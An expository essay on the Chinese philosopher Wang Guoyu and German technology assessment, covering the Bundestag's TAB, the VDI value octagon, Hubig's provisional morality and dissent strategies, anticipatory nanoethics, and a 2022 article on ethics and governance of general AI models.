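# Wang Guoyu on technology assessment and German-Chinese exchange in philosophy of technology

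## German technology assessment and Wang Guoyu's route to it

Wang Guoyu is a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai who trained partly in Berlin and Stuttgart and has written about German technology ethics for Chinese readers. The German debate she studied developed alongside technology assessment (TA, in German *Technikfolgenabschätzung*), the organised study of a technology's possible consequences to advise those who make decisions about it.

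Grunwald and Frigo (2026), in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology*, distinguish three settings for TA: advice to policymakers, dialogue with the public, and work inside engineering projects. The text is a long interview in which Giovanni Frigo, an ethicist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), questions Armin Grunwald, a physicist turned philosopher who heads both KIT's institute for TA and the TA office that serves the German parliament. Grunwald thinks the engineering branch may well be the largest, if one counts every study of a product's environmental footprint. Advice to policymakers is the most visible. Assessors in that setting study what a legislature can change (safety standards, research funding, incentives, and infrastructure) and do not design anything themselves.

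### What a parliament orders and what it receives

The procedure is easiest to follow in the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, which has its own Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). According to TAB's *Working method*, any committee or parliamentary group may propose a study. TAB responds to each proposal with a statement on whether the study is scientifically feasible and what its aims and methods might be. A small group of members, one from each party, discusses the proposals with TAB and selects topics by consensus. The Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment then decides.

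Once a project starts, TAB's staff gather the existing research and commission reports from outside experts. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary TA offices, the staff often involve representatives of groups in society before the work is complete, so that members hear opinions as well as findings early, and combine everything in a final report. TAB's *Client and addressees* explains that the same small group of members prepares the committee's acceptance of the result. Final reports usually appear as printed papers of the Bundestag, which anyone can read.

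Grunwald says that TAB gives members of parliament several options, with the arguments for and against each, whereas academies of science often tell governments what to do. He compares the assessor to someone who draws a map of the future, marking the roads with their costs and likely conflicts, and leaves politicians to choose where to drive. Parliament decides what TAB studies, but their contract guarantees TAB's scientific autonomy in how it carries out the study.

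### From Washington to Karlsruhe

TA began in the United States Congress, out of practical need and without much theory. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 led to an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's description of the office's task, which was to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Asbestos is the standard example of why legislators wanted such an office. It worked well for decades before the damage to people's lungs became clear. By the time Congress closed the OTA in 1995, several European parliaments had their own TA offices.

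German politicians often looked to the OTA as a model, but they did not agree on one of their own until 1989. A first study commission of the Bundestag drew criticism for its recommendation on how to organise TA. A second commission presented three competing models, as TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* recounts. Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted the existing research committee to take on TA and steer it politically. Under the resolution that followed, the Bundestag put the scientific work out to tender, and on 29 August 1990 it signed a contract with the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre for a three-year pilot phase, according to EPTA.

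The office was housed at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, which had a department for applied systems analysis. The economist Herbert Paschen, whom TAB credits with founding TA there, became the office's first director. The Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung*, a chapter in a parliamentary handbook, gives the reasons for keeping the office outside the parliamentary administration: closeness to existing expertise, administrative flexibility, and a smaller risk of party-political influence. In 1995 the department became the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), now part of KIT. ITAS still runs TAB, and KIT's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023) announced an extension of the arrangement to 2028.

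### Estimating consequences and evaluating them

Technology assessment covers two jobs, and the history of the refrigerator shows the difference between them. Early household models used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if a pipe leaked. Around 1930 manufacturers began to switch to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are far less toxic. Decades later chemists found that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Many refrigerators now use isobutane, which does not damage the ozone layer but is flammable.

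An assessor estimates the consequences by asking how often refrigerators leak, how much gas escapes, how likely a fire is and what the gas does in the upper atmosphere. Evaluating those consequences means deciding how much additional fire risk in a kitchen is acceptable for a given benefit to the atmosphere, which measuring leaks cannot settle. The encyclopedia article *German Perspectives* holds that TA has to keep identifying consequences separate from assessing them, yet bring both into one discussion. This seems right, because an assessor with no idea of what matters would not know which leaks to measure.

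German has a separate word for the second task, *Technikbewertung* (technology evaluation), which means judging a technology and its consequences against stated values. It is the title of guideline 3780 of the Association of German Engineers (VDI), first published in March 1991. The bilingual edition, VDI's *Technikbewertung* (2000), translates the word as "technology assessment", so the English text doesn't show the distinction.

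The guideline defines evaluation as a planned procedure with four stages. The evaluators analyse the state of a technology and how it might develop. They estimate its direct and indirect consequences, and those of possible alternatives. They judge these consequences against defined goals and values, then use that judgement to work out options for action. The stages do not run strictly in one direction. According to the guideline's glossary, which Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Begriffsbestimmungen aus dem Glossar der VDI-Richtlinie* reproduces for schoolteachers in lightly edited form, anyone who identifies unwanted consequences usually discovers further goals. For example, protecting the ozone layer was not a goal for refrigerator designers in 1930.

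For the judging stage the guideline names eight fields of value, which engineers know as the value octagon.

| Field of value | German term | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | *Funktionsfähigkeit* | usability, reliability, service life, technical efficiency |
| Economy | *Wirtschaftlichkeit* | low cost, profit, survival and growth of the firm |
| Prosperity | *Wohlstand* | meeting needs, growth, employment, fair distribution |
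| Safety | *Sicherheit* | bodily integrity, survival, low risk of damage |
| Health | *Gesundheit* | physical and mental well-being, life expectancy |
| Environmental quality | *Umweltqualität* | protection of landscape and species, sparing use of resources, low emissions |
| Personality development | *Persönlichkeitsentfaltung* | freedom of action and opinion, creativity, privacy |
| Societal quality | *Gesellschaftsqualität* | participation, solidarity, cultural identity, order, justice |

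The glossary says that two goals compete when pursuing one impairs the attainment of the other. Safety and environmental quality compete in this way in the design of a refrigerator. Replacing CFCs with isobutane reduces the harm to the atmosphere but brings a flammable gas into the kitchen. Engineers can lessen the conflict by using less gas and components that do not spark, but these measures may cost money, in which case economy must be weighed as well.

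The octagon contains no rule for deciding which value takes priority. According to the commentary by Lehrerfortbildung BW, the list helps people name the values at stake, but they still have to weigh them. Geldermann (2018), in *Integrierte Technikbewertung*, a handbook chapter on production and logistics, concludes that firms must set priorities case by case. She recommends formal methods in which the evaluators give each criterion a weight, compute a ranking of the alternatives and check how far it changes when the weights change. These methods make the weights explicit and open to criticism, but they cannot determine which weights are right.

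Grunwald has a different reservation about the guideline, which rests on the hope that engineers who build good values into a product will largely avoid bad side effects. He sees a remnant of determinism in this hope, because people use products in ways no designer expected. He still wants engineers to understand ethics, but he would also have products observed after they leave the factory.

### How far an assessor may judge

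If evaluating technology requires values, an office that advises a parliament has to decide whose values to use, or whether to evaluate at all. German scholars debated this in the 1990s. In a 1999 article, Grunwald argued that technology ethics and TA each lacked what the other had. Ethicists knew too little about how technologies and policies come about, while assessors knew a great deal about that but gave no guidance because they avoided moral judgement. One of his examples was TAB, whose statutes bar it from making prescriptive recommendations. Yet the choice of terms in a report already carries some judgement. For example, a comparison of refrigerants that covers household safety but not the atmosphere favours CFCs even if it recommends nothing.

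The philosophers held that people can argue rationally about whether a technology is acceptable, much as they argue about facts. Carl Friedrich Gethmann directed an academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler that developed this view under the name "rational TA", with Grunwald as his deputy. Social scientists on the opposing side considered value statements merely subjective. They could offer research into the values people actually hold, so that developers could fit technology to those values. The ethicists replied, with good reason, that the fact that most people accept a risk does not show that they ought to accept it. Advocates of participation took a third position, that legitimate criteria could come only from fair procedures that include citizens and the people affected.

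In the 2026 interview, Grunwald describes the quarrel as largely over. He says hardly anyone in TA still believes that assessors can avoid value questions, and that they must now handle these questions openly. On this view, ethicists argue conditionally rather than announce what is morally right. For example, if a society holds that nobody may shift serious harm onto later generations, then certain refrigerants are unacceptable, whatever they cost to replace. Surveys inform the discussion but do not settle it, and the people affected take part. Grunwald has also dropped the label "rational TA", partly because it implied that everyone else was irrational.

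This account of the agreement comes from one participant, Grunwald, who heads Germany's main institutions in the field. The agreement obliges assessors to discuss values openly, but it does not specify who prevails when discussion fails to resolve a conflict. Grunwald lists this as an open question, along with how the results of citizens' forums relate to the decisions of elected bodies.

His own position is that the assessor should be an "honest broker", a phrase he takes from the American political scientist Roger Pielke for someone who widens the range of options and leaves the choice to others. Grunwald and Frigo discuss an obvious difficulty with this, since TA is also meant to make a difference. Grunwald answers that a broker has influence anyway. TAB's study of a blackout had an effect before the office published any results, because merely asking the question put the subject on the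 agenda. Adding an option can also refute the claim that there is no alternative. And since the assessor describes each option by criteria such as sustainability, the assessment does not present them as equal. This last point concedes a good deal to the critics of neutrality, because a broker who chooses the criteria does some of the evaluating. The defence of the role therefore has to rest on being open about that choice.

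Grunwald does set a limit to neutrality. He imagines a dictator who commissions a careful study of surveillance systems to find the one that is hardest for opponents to hack. The facts might be correct and the means well suited to the end, but Grunwald would refuse to call the study TA, because its purpose is unjustifiable and it excludes the people affected. He considers inclusion part of the definition of TA, but adds that inclusion need not take the form of Western democracy. When Frigo asks what a non-Western TA would look like, Grunwald declines to answer, saying that people in other cultures have to work that out themselves, with European assessors as partners at most.

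### Wang's path

Wang came to this field through philosophy and the German language. She took her first degree in philosophy at Fudan in 1984, taught there as an assistant until 1989, and completed a master's degree in philosophy and German language and literature at the Free University of Berlin in 1997, according to Fudan University's *Guoyu Wang* (2026). Back in China, she directed an institute for the literature of the German-speaking countries at Dalian University of Foreign Languages. She then made two research visits to the philosophy department in Magdeburg, in 2000 and 2003, on grants from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD). In 2002 she moved to Dalian University of Technology. She was deputy director and later director of a Center for German Philosophy of Technology there, according to a second version of her CV, Fudan University's *Wang Guoyu*.

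Wang's decisive German connection was with Stuttgart, where she was a visiting professor in the philosophy department from August 2005 to August 2008. In July 2007 she received her doctorate from Dalian under a joint training arrangement with Stuttgart. Christoph Hubig was then based in the department. He helped lead the VDI's work on engineering ethics, and his "provisional morality" offers rules for acting while final moral answers are missing. Neither CV lists a post or a research stay in Karlsruhe. From 2009 to 2012 Wang held a grant from China's National Social Science Fund for a project on the theoretical foundations and social mechanisms of German technology ethics, and in 2018 Science Press in Beijing published her book on the same subject. By then she was back at Fudan, where she had been professor of philosophy since 2016. Since November 2022 she has directed the university's Institute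 of Technology Ethics for Human Future, which carries the names of both Fudan and the China Association for Science and Technology.

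## Deciding with uncertain consequences and conflicting values

The engineers' guideline lists the values at stake in a technology but does not rank them. Christoph Hubig, the Stuttgart philosopher with whom Wang published, developed a theory for people who have to decide without such a ranking. In *Die Kunst des Möglichen II* ("The Art of the Possible II"), Hubig (2007) presents the ethics of technology as a provisional morality. People often cannot predict what a technology will do, and they disagree about what would be good. He argues that they should then protect the ability to choose and to revise their choices.

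### Why general moral theories are not enough

The argument begins with uncertainty. Hubig treats a technology as more than a means to a given end. A house keeps out the weather, but it also makes many ways of living possible. Large technical systems also open up some possibilities and close off others. An assessor therefore has to consider both a technology's likely effects and what people will still be able to do later, often without reliable probabilities. In *Handbuch Technikethik*, a handbook of technology ethics, Grunwald (2013) similarly starts from the premise that people can only partly foresee the consequences of technology, so ethicists have to judge under uncertainty.

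The second premise is that there are many values and they conflict. Hubig finds disagreement at three levels: what the situation is, since people's values affect what they see as a problem; what counts as a benefit or a harm; and how to justify values at all. Nearly everyone endorses sustainability, for example, but people disagree about what to sustain. Some want to preserve particular natural resources. Others want to preserve what those resources do for us and would accept substitutes, and others care most about the social structures that a good life needs. Hubig sees a similar tension in China between a traditional view of human beings as part of nature and a campaign, begun in 1971, to turn waste into useful material.

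He concludes from this that no single moral theory can settle cases from its principles alone. Kant's ethics includes a duty to help people in need but does not determine how to help them. In discourse ethics, which Jürgen Habermas helped develop, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free argument. Hubig objects that the conditions for taking part in such an argument are also open to dispute. He does not discard these theories. Duties still set limits, for example on the technical alteration of human beings, and practical prudence guides design within those limits.

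The last step is to look for what every act of valuing requires, namely someone capable of forming judgements and something to choose between. Hubig draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the same goods give unequal people unequal real possibilities, and who counted the ability to choose as part of well-being. This foundation is not neutral, because a person who ranks obedience above judgement has no reason to accept it. Hubig openly excludes traditions that use dogmatic education or oppression to undermine independent judgement. But the commitment is modest, because an assessor who consults the people affected already shares much of it.

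In his preface, Hubig disputes Grunwald's 1996 argument that ethicists of technology should confine themselves to rational methods for handling conflicts over risk. Grunwald thought their general principles did not reach any identifiable decision-maker. Hubig replied that this restriction leaves ethics with little more than the prevention of harm. He wanted ethicists to examine how technologies shape the range of later decisions, including whether people will still be able to have such conflicts.

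### Rules for a journey

Hubig takes the term "provisional morality" from René Descartes, who in 1637 set out four rules to live by while he had no secure moral knowledge. The first is to keep to proven customs and laws, so that anyone who proposes something new has to justify it. The second is to pick the most promising course when uncertain and stick to it, like a traveller lost in a forest who keeps walking in one direction. The third is to attempt nothing beyond one's powers, and the fourth is to keep improving one's judgement.

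The first three rules are in tension, and Hubig considers this a strength. Custom may offer no answer to a new problem, so people need the second rule. The third rule guards against following a chosen course so stubbornly that further weighing may become impossible. Descartes relied on individual judgement to balance the rules. Hubig doubts that any individual can now oversee enough of a technological culture to do this, so he adds procedures for groups.

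Provisional morality means rules that guide action while final moral answers are missing and that keep decisions open to revision. In *ドイツにおける技術倫理の特徴*, a Japanese study of German engineering ethics, Kitano quotes Hubig's three senses of "provisional": looking ahead, making provision against harm, and being preliminary. Descartes hoped to build a permanent moral house one day. Hubig considers that hope unfounded and asks instead what makes a good tent. It should withstand storms, adapt to different ground, be easy to repair and tolerate mistakes by the people who put it up. He thinks similar criteria suit energy systems and nuclear waste storage.

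### Option values and legacy values

Balancing rules case by case could justify almost anything, so Hubig introduces two kinds of value to guide it. One is option value, the worth of keeping future choices open. He illustrates it with the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's example of a forest. Besides supplying timber, a forest matters to people who have never walked in it but might one day, to people with aesthetic, religious or scientific interests, and to later generations. Economists name these benefits separately, but Hubig groups them all under option value because each preserves a possible relation to the forest.

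A legacy value is the worth of preserving the conditions under which people become able to choose. Economists also use the German word, *Vermächtniswert*, for the value of leaving a good to later generations. Hubig instead means social structures, such as education, in which people learn to judge and, if they see fit, to reject what they have inherited. He gives the small example of the Lac de Sainte-Croix, a reservoir in France, where planners rebuilt a flooded town with the same structure on the new shore instead of scattering its residents among anonymous housing elsewhere.

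Hubig uses both values to compare the available options. He favours the option that preserves more and rejects any that would irreversibly destroy the whole range of choice or people's capacity to judge.

The two values conflict when people dissolve a social structure in order to gain options. Hubig's example is medical research that widens the range of treatments but encourages people to value human life at certain stages by its usefulness. He fears that this would dull moral judgement. In such conflicts he puts legacy values first, because respecting them does not prevent new options from arising, whereas pursuing options can destroy a legacy. This is convincing for extreme cases but less so for ordinary ones. If the residents' ties to their town had counted at all as a reason against flooding it, there would be no reservoir. Hubig admits that his priority rule only points towards a solution,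 because people may also disagree about which structures carry legacy value.

### Licensing a genetically modified crop

Hubig uses the term "dissent management" for procedures that let people act together while they still disagree about values, and his book describes seven strategies for it. He sees disagreement as valuable rather than as a fault to remove. It has legacy value because it reflects the different lives that people have already made for themselves, and option value because it keeps different judgements available.

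| Strategy | What happens |
|---|---|
| Individual choice | Each person decides and bears the benefits and risks |
| Regional choice | Groups in different circumstances adopt different solutions |
| Compensation | The parties serve one aim in one place and the other aim elsewhere |
| Return to the root | The parties drop the options on offer and look for new ways to meet the underlying need |
| Moratorium | The parties postpone the decision |
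| Prohibition | An institution bans an option that would end the ability to choose |
| Compromise | Each side gives up part of its aim |

Suppose a ministry has to decide whether to license a modified crop that grows on salty soil. Hubig would initially let shoppers decide about modified food, provided that labels give them enough information, because individual choice leaves the most room for disagreement. But the crop may reduce biodiversity as it spreads, change soils irreversibly and make farmers dependent on seed producers, in which case one shopper's choice also affects people who chose differently.

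The ministry could turn to regional choice. For Hubig, a "region" is a shared problem and need not be a place on a map. He contrasts countries that already produce more food than they need with regions of parched or salty soil where few species live anyway. People in the first group may refuse the crop and still accept that the second group has good reasons to plant it. This works only if the effects do not add up to global damage that nobody can compensate for.

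Compensation would mean allowing the crop in some areas and restoring habitats in others. Hubig's example is the Main–Danube Canal, whose supporters and opponents both argued on conservation grounds. They settled on a smaller canal that still harmed habitats and, he says, could not take large container ships. He would have preferred to build a full-size canal and restore nature extensively elsewhere. The case counts against that particular compromise more than against compromise in general. People who live beside a lost wetland may also see little difference between compromise and compensation.

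Hubig would next go back to the need behind the problem. Here the need is food, which better soil management or another crop might supply. He reasons the same way about energy. People need heat, light and mobility, and efficient buildings can meet part of that need without another power station.

Option and legacy values can also conflict in this case. The crop gives farmers on poor land an additional choice, but it may damage a legacy value if it displaces a practice of saving and exchanging seed through which young farmers learn to judge varieties for themselves. Under Hubig's definition, the practice has legacy value if it helps people become independent judges, regardless of its age. The village and the seed company may well disagree about whether it does.

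If the dangers remain incalculable and the need is not urgent, the ministry should wait. Hubig applies this to the switch to CFCs in refrigerators. He thinks the known dangers of the older coolants should not have justified the switch, because the pressure to replace them was fairly low. He also opposes sealing nuclear waste away for good and prefers storage that people can reach and repair, because later generations may find better methods.

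Hubig takes seriously the worry that keeping options open favours delay. The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted decision-makers to give precedence to the worst forecast, and Hubig criticises him for neglecting the risks of doing nothing. Hubig thinks a moratorium should end once people can calculate the dangers, and that an emergency can justify taking a risk sooner. In his view, excessive caution damages option values, just as recklessness damages legacy values. But he places the burden of proof on the optimistic forecasts, which favours waiting, and waiting harms the farmers with salty fields. Repairable waste stores also burden the later generations whose options they protect, because those generations will have to maintain them.

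Hubig reserves prohibition for options that would make further choice impossible, such as engineered microorganisms that multiply out of control. If the crop posed a similar threat, the ministry could ban it, but he would not ban the underlying research, which might lead to a safer plant. He also considers a ban unwise if people can easily evade it.

### From the engineer to the institution

No single engineer could carry out this procedure. Hubig's *Technikbewertung auf der Basis einer Institutionenethik* ("Technology Evaluation on the Basis of an Ethics of Institutions") ties the limits of individual responsibility to the uncertainty of consequences. Technologies open and close ranges of possible action, and in modern society it is mainly institutions and organisations that influence those ranges. Hubig's *Verantwortung für die Technik* ("Responsibility for Technology") makes an exception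 for simple tools. Making or using a hammer is still an individual act, whereas modern technology as a whole is different in kind.

Hubig defines institutional action as opening or restricting the means, ends and roles from which individuals choose. A railway, for example, publishes a timetable, runs trains and advertises a certain image of the traveller. Passengers still decide whether and where to travel, but only among the options the railway has made possible.

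Engineers keep some responsibility of their own. Hubig helped write the code of ethics that the VDI published in 2002. Under the code, as Kitano summarizes it, engineers share responsibility for joint work, which includes informing users about foreseeable misuse. They also have a "strategic" responsibility to point out mistaken developments and propose alternatives. The VDI in turn commits itself to advise, mediate and protect. One reason was an American scandal over BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system, where engineers lost their jobs after correctly warning of safety defects. Hubig told Kitano in 2009 that Germany still had too few advice offices and hotlines for engineers in such conflicts.

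Several philosophers doubted that institutions could bear moral responsibility. Gimmler objected that merely enabling people to act has too little moral content. Hans Lenk thought that Hubig's approach covered only individuals who fill a role, and others held that only individuals can be moral subjects. Hubig replied that by action he meant choosing one's ends as well as one's means and being able to give reasons for both. An institution that only trains people to respond to incentives fails by this standard. He also replied that organisations follow patterns of action that no single employee has chosen. The second reply is stronger because it explains why replacing one official often changes little.

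Power is a harder problem. People can negotiate the first three strategies and the compromise strategy among themselves, but an institution may impose the other three against present opinion for the sake of later generations, who cannot object if it misjudges their interests. Hubig asks repeatedly who has the authority to define basic needs or order a ban, and he concedes that staff can bend an organisation to their own interests. His safeguards are public forums, transparent systems, and exit points through which users can withdraw. He also argues that decision-makers' limited view does less damage when they choose options that tolerate error. Exit points are a real check, because anyone can test whether they work. But the safeguards do not settle who selects the strategy, and a ministry can gain a large advantage in the argument by calling its own preference a "return to the root".

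### Wang's article and book

In 2007 Wang and Hubig published a ten-page article in the Chinese journal *Philosophical Research*. Hubig's list of publications, *Veröffentlichungen* (2024), gives its English title as "Technological Ethics in terms of the Frame of System of Socio-Technology". Ropohl (1999), in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*, traces the idea of a socio-technical system to labour studies at the Tavistock Institute in London around the end of the 1950s. Günter Ropohl, a Frankfurt philosopher who edited several books with Hubig, brought the idea into the philosophy of technology. It would suit an ethics of institutions, since responsibility for a system of people and devices can hardly rest with one engineer. It is unclear from the title whether Wang and Hubig discuss Ropohl, or which of them contributed which argument.

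The titles of Wang's later research project and her 2018 book, which Fudan University lists as *The Theory and Mechanism of Technical Ethics in Germany*, both pair theory with the means of putting it into practice. Hubig does the same when he moves from provisional morality to institutions. The titles suggest at most a shared interest in theory and practice, and are not evidence that Wang accepts Hubig's seven strategies or his priority for legacy values. Chinese readers do not depend on her for those ideas, because Hubig lists a Chinese translation of his 2007 book and a paper on legacy and option values that appeared in Beijing in 2009.

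## The case for assessing technologies before their effects are known

Hubig wants decision-makers to protect option values, but options tend to disappear as a technology spreads. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980. People can change a new technology fairly easily, but they do not yet know what effects it will have. Once they know, so many firms and users depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. With CFCs in refrigerators, for example, an industry had grown up around the gases by the time chemists discovered that they damage the ozone layer.

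Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, and Chinese writers also use the name when discussing the ethics governance of science and technology (科技伦理治理), meaning the rules, committees and reviews that steer research on ethical grounds. *An Analysis of the Epistemological Foundation*, a Chinese article on future-oriented governance, traces the dilemma to limits of knowledge: people recognise effects late, struggle to predict them, and lack suitable standards for checking predictions. Wang had described much the same problem in a 2011 article on nanotechnology, without mentioning Collingridge.

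### Wang's argument from uncertainty

Nanotechnology is the study and manipulation of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Wang, Gong and Zhang (2011), in *Nanoethics*, reviewed the ethical debate about it while all three were at Dalian. They argue that ethicists cannot wait until the technology is mature and its problems are irreversible, but that anyone who passes moral judgement on an uncertain vision runs a "moral risk", an idea they take from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They do not elaborate, but presumably a mistaken verdict could do harm, for example by holding up a useful medical treatment. This adds to Collingridge's problem, because people may have to answer for a judgement they made in ignorance.

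The argument begins with why nanotechnology is so hard to judge. People do not agree on what it is, and UNESCO counted dozens of definitions. Its purposes are also open. Wang and her co-authors call it an "enabling technology", meaning that it makes other things possible or improves them and is not itself a final product or a particular process. Its uses range from spaceflight to everyday life. Evaluating it therefore means evaluating possibilities, and in 2011 most discussion of its social effects still rested on imagination.

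Citing a 2008 book by Grunwald, the three authors next argue that neither logical deduction nor experience can establish what nanotechnology will do. Scenarios do not solve this problem, because their writers start from present knowledge and norms. The authors apply this to optimists and pessimists alike.

Wang and her co-authors see uncertainty as a reason for ethical reflection, and argue that ethicists should not stay silent until they know more. Doing nothing would evade a responsibility, because risky activities affect people's lives and property. An ethical framework becomes more important where knowledge and experience cannot show people the limits of what they may do.

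If today's norms are a doubtful measure of a future technology, so is a framework written today. The authors reply briefly, again drawing on Grunwald, who thinks people can judge some ends and means without predicting consequences. One of their own examples supports him. Someone could hide tracking devices in food so that a person swallows them, and nobody needs a forecast to object to tracking people without their consent. The reply works less well for a new industrial coating, where the moral question depends largely on whether the particles make anyone ill.

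The final premise is that the future of a technology is not fixed. Researchers, firms, users and others shape it together, so ethicists can help shape it instead of judging it at the end. The article cites a researcher named Steinfeldt for the point that the scope for prevention is greatest during research and shrinks as the technology takes form. Wang and her co-authors conclude that nanotechnology can and should be morally assessed. They are arguing for anticipatory assessment, which begins while a technology is still being developed and can be changed.

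Other philosophers were also turning to early assessment. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, proposed studying a technology at the research and introduction stage by anticipating possible devices, uses and social consequences. He thinks only sound forecasting and futures studies can overcome the problem of uncertainty. Wang expects less from forecasts, and her argument depends on them less, at least where a technology's purpose is objectionable in itself. Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, reported that ethicists were paying growing attention to early intervention, but he still named uncertainty as the field's main problem.

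### Three methods and a public

The 2011 article describes three ways of assessing nanotechnology early. In one of these, prospective assessment, the assessor infers likely results from the features of a material. According to the article, this method has helped people identify the risks of nanoparticles to health and the environment and take precautions.

In process-tracking assessment, the assessor compares a specific nanotechnology product with existing alternatives. The article attributes its examples to researchers at the Karlsruhe institute for TA. One study compared a nano-coating with water-based, solvent-based and powder coatings, and another compared the ecological effects of carbon nanotube and iron oxide catalysts. The article shows that Wang knew research from Karlsruhe through publications, a much looser tie than her years in Stuttgart.

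Constructive assessment divides a technology's life into stages, from basic research to disposal, and looks for precautions and the people responsible at each stage. In his interview with Frigo, Grunwald calls it probably the best-known case of theory improving the practice of TA. The theory is social constructivism, which explains technologies as products of many people's choices. Wang and her co-authors add an American version, "real-time technology assessment", developed by David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, in which social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers from the start. They study earlier innovations for comparison. The dispute over genetically modified food, for instance, may help them anticipate how the public will receive nanotechnology. They also map who is researching what, hold hearings and citizens' conferences, and then assess the options.

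The comparison of coatings is closest to ordinary technology assessment and has the firmest evidence, because both products already exist and can be measured. For the same reason, it comes later than Wang's argument requires. Inference from a material's features can begin sooner but covers fewer social effects. Constructive assessment can start at the research stage, but it depends on researchers and funders being willing to change course.

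Wang and her co-authors overstate how far these methods depart from an older, retrospective kind of TA, since Congress had already asked its own office for early indications in 1972. The larger change is that constructive assessors try to influence research while it is under way, whereas a parliamentary office such as TAB informs legislators.

The 2011 article also argues for public involvement. Taxpayers fund most basic research in nanotechnology, in China as elsewhere, so they have a right to know where it is heading and to help decide. A few people often collect the profits while many bear the risks to health and the environment. The article cites Chinese resistance to the large-scale planting of genetically modified rice as evidence that people increasingly demand information and a choice. It acknowledges that most people know little about nanotechnology, and it proposes scholars in the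 humanities and social sciences as mediators, on the grounds that they are trained to represent the public interest. That claim is open to doubt, because these scholars have no authority to speak for the public comparable to the mandate TAB has from an elected parliament.

Wang and her co-authors had another reason for wanting early assessment. They write that nanoethics grew out of both fear of nanotechnology and fear that public hostility would stop it. By 2003 the ETC Group, an environmental organisation registered in Canada, was calling for a worldwide moratorium on research. Three scholars who responded to such calls reported that the United States had allocated between 16 and 28 million dollars to research on social effects in 2001, but less than half had been spent. They thought ethicists had to catch up quickly to keep nanotechnology research from being halted. Wang and her co-authors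 likewise insist that ethical reflection does not mean opposition, and that without a global framework, reckless competition between countries would eventually hold nanotechnology back.

Protecting people and protecting research can require different things, and this matters for the "ethics of feasibility" that Wang presented in a talk at the University of California, Santa Barbara, *Nanoethics Based on the Principle of Feasibility* (2014). She proposed emphasising whether nanotechnology is socially acceptable, instead of looking only at its negative consequences, and reported on surveys of workplace safety and public perception in China. An objection German ethicists made in the 1990s, that people's acceptance of a risk does not make it acceptable, could also be raised against relying on such surveys. Wang seems to have meant more than popularity, since the 2011 article calls for standards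 for judging whether an action is ethically feasible, but it does not supply them.

Wang later led a major National Social Science Fund project on ethical issues in advanced technologies, which ran from 2012 to 2018. According to Fudan University, she published a reply to the American philosopher Carl Mitcham in 2021, on "big" and "small" issues in the philosophy of technology, and an article on three levels of ethics governance in 2023. The titles do not show whether she revised any step of the 2011 argument.

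### General AI models before ChatGPT

Wang applied early assessment to artificial intelligence in an article published in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of General Models* (Teng, Wang and Wang 2022) examines models that developers train on very large amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Wang Guoyu's co-authors, Teng Yan and Wang Yingchun, worked at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which funded the article and was developing such a model itself.

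The authors call these models an enabling technology, as Wang had called nanotechnology. They emphasise two features, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that abilities appear during training that nobody specifically built in. Homogenisation means that developers use similar designs everywhere and build many applications on the same few models, so every application inherits its model's faults. By February 2022 more than 320 applications were using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Homogenisation thus worsens the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, because each new application gives somebody a reason to resist changing the underlying model.

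The article sorts the risks into three levels.

| Level | Main problems | An example in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | uncertainty, truthfulness, reliability | An image model took a green apple for an iPod after researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on it |
| Data | bias, toxic language, fairness, privacy | In a test on 10,000 photographs of faces, a model was more likely to class men and people under 20 as criminals |
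| Computing power | energy use, emissions, global justice | Training runs for common language models produced between 0.012 and 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |

The third level includes questions of justice. People in rich countries gain most from the models, while climate change harms poorer countries most and also affects later generations. In 2011 Wang and her co-authors described a similar distinction made by Grunwald, who thought nanotechnology might help later generations by saving resources but increase inequality among people alive now.

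Teng, Wang and Wang then explain what the models do to their users, drawing on the American philosopher Don Ihde, who studied how technologies stand between people and the world. People look through glasses, but when they read a gauge, they know the world only as the instrument represents it. For general models, Teng, Wang and Wang replace Ihde's "human–technology–world" with "human–model (data)–world". A language model learns which words tend to occur together, so it continues "bread and" with "jam". Its output therefore mirrors the training data, including any prejudice in them, and users may mistake this for a picture of the world. Users also cannot rely on a model as they rely on glasses, because they cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

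The article refers briefly to the German debate here. According to the article, the result depends on which data people select, by what standards, and how they define the central concepts. It cites a 2005 Chinese article on the methods of technology assessment and value conflict, which it attributes to Hubig and Wang. Hubig's own publication list gives no co-author for that article, so Wang's part in it is uncertain.

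In 2022, developers were already removing toxic text from training data, training models further on small, carefully chosen data sets, and releasing the models in stages. The paper found these precautions piecemeal. One common filter scored a comment 0.6 if six out of ten raters considered it toxic, which shows how many people object but not how serious the offence is. The paper also objected to developers alone deciding which uses of their models were ethical, because this concentrates power and makes ethical review less effective.

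They recommend interdisciplinary ethics committees with transparent rules, and third-party review. They also want ethics to be part of the whole process, including the training of researchers and users. To prevent conflicts of value, they want developers to explore ways of designing values into models from an early stage.

Some of this resembles TA as the VDI guideline describes it. The article analyses the state of the technology, estimates its consequences and proposes action, but it largely omits weighing the consequences against each other. For example, a larger model might be more reliable but use more energy, and the article offers no way to choose between reliability and lower energy use. Nor does it set out alternatives for a decision-maker, as TAB does for parliament. The committees and reviews belong to ethics governance, and the account of the "human–model (data)–world" relation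 is philosophy of technology. The article is also less anticipatory than the one on nanotechnology, because most of its examples concern models that already existed.

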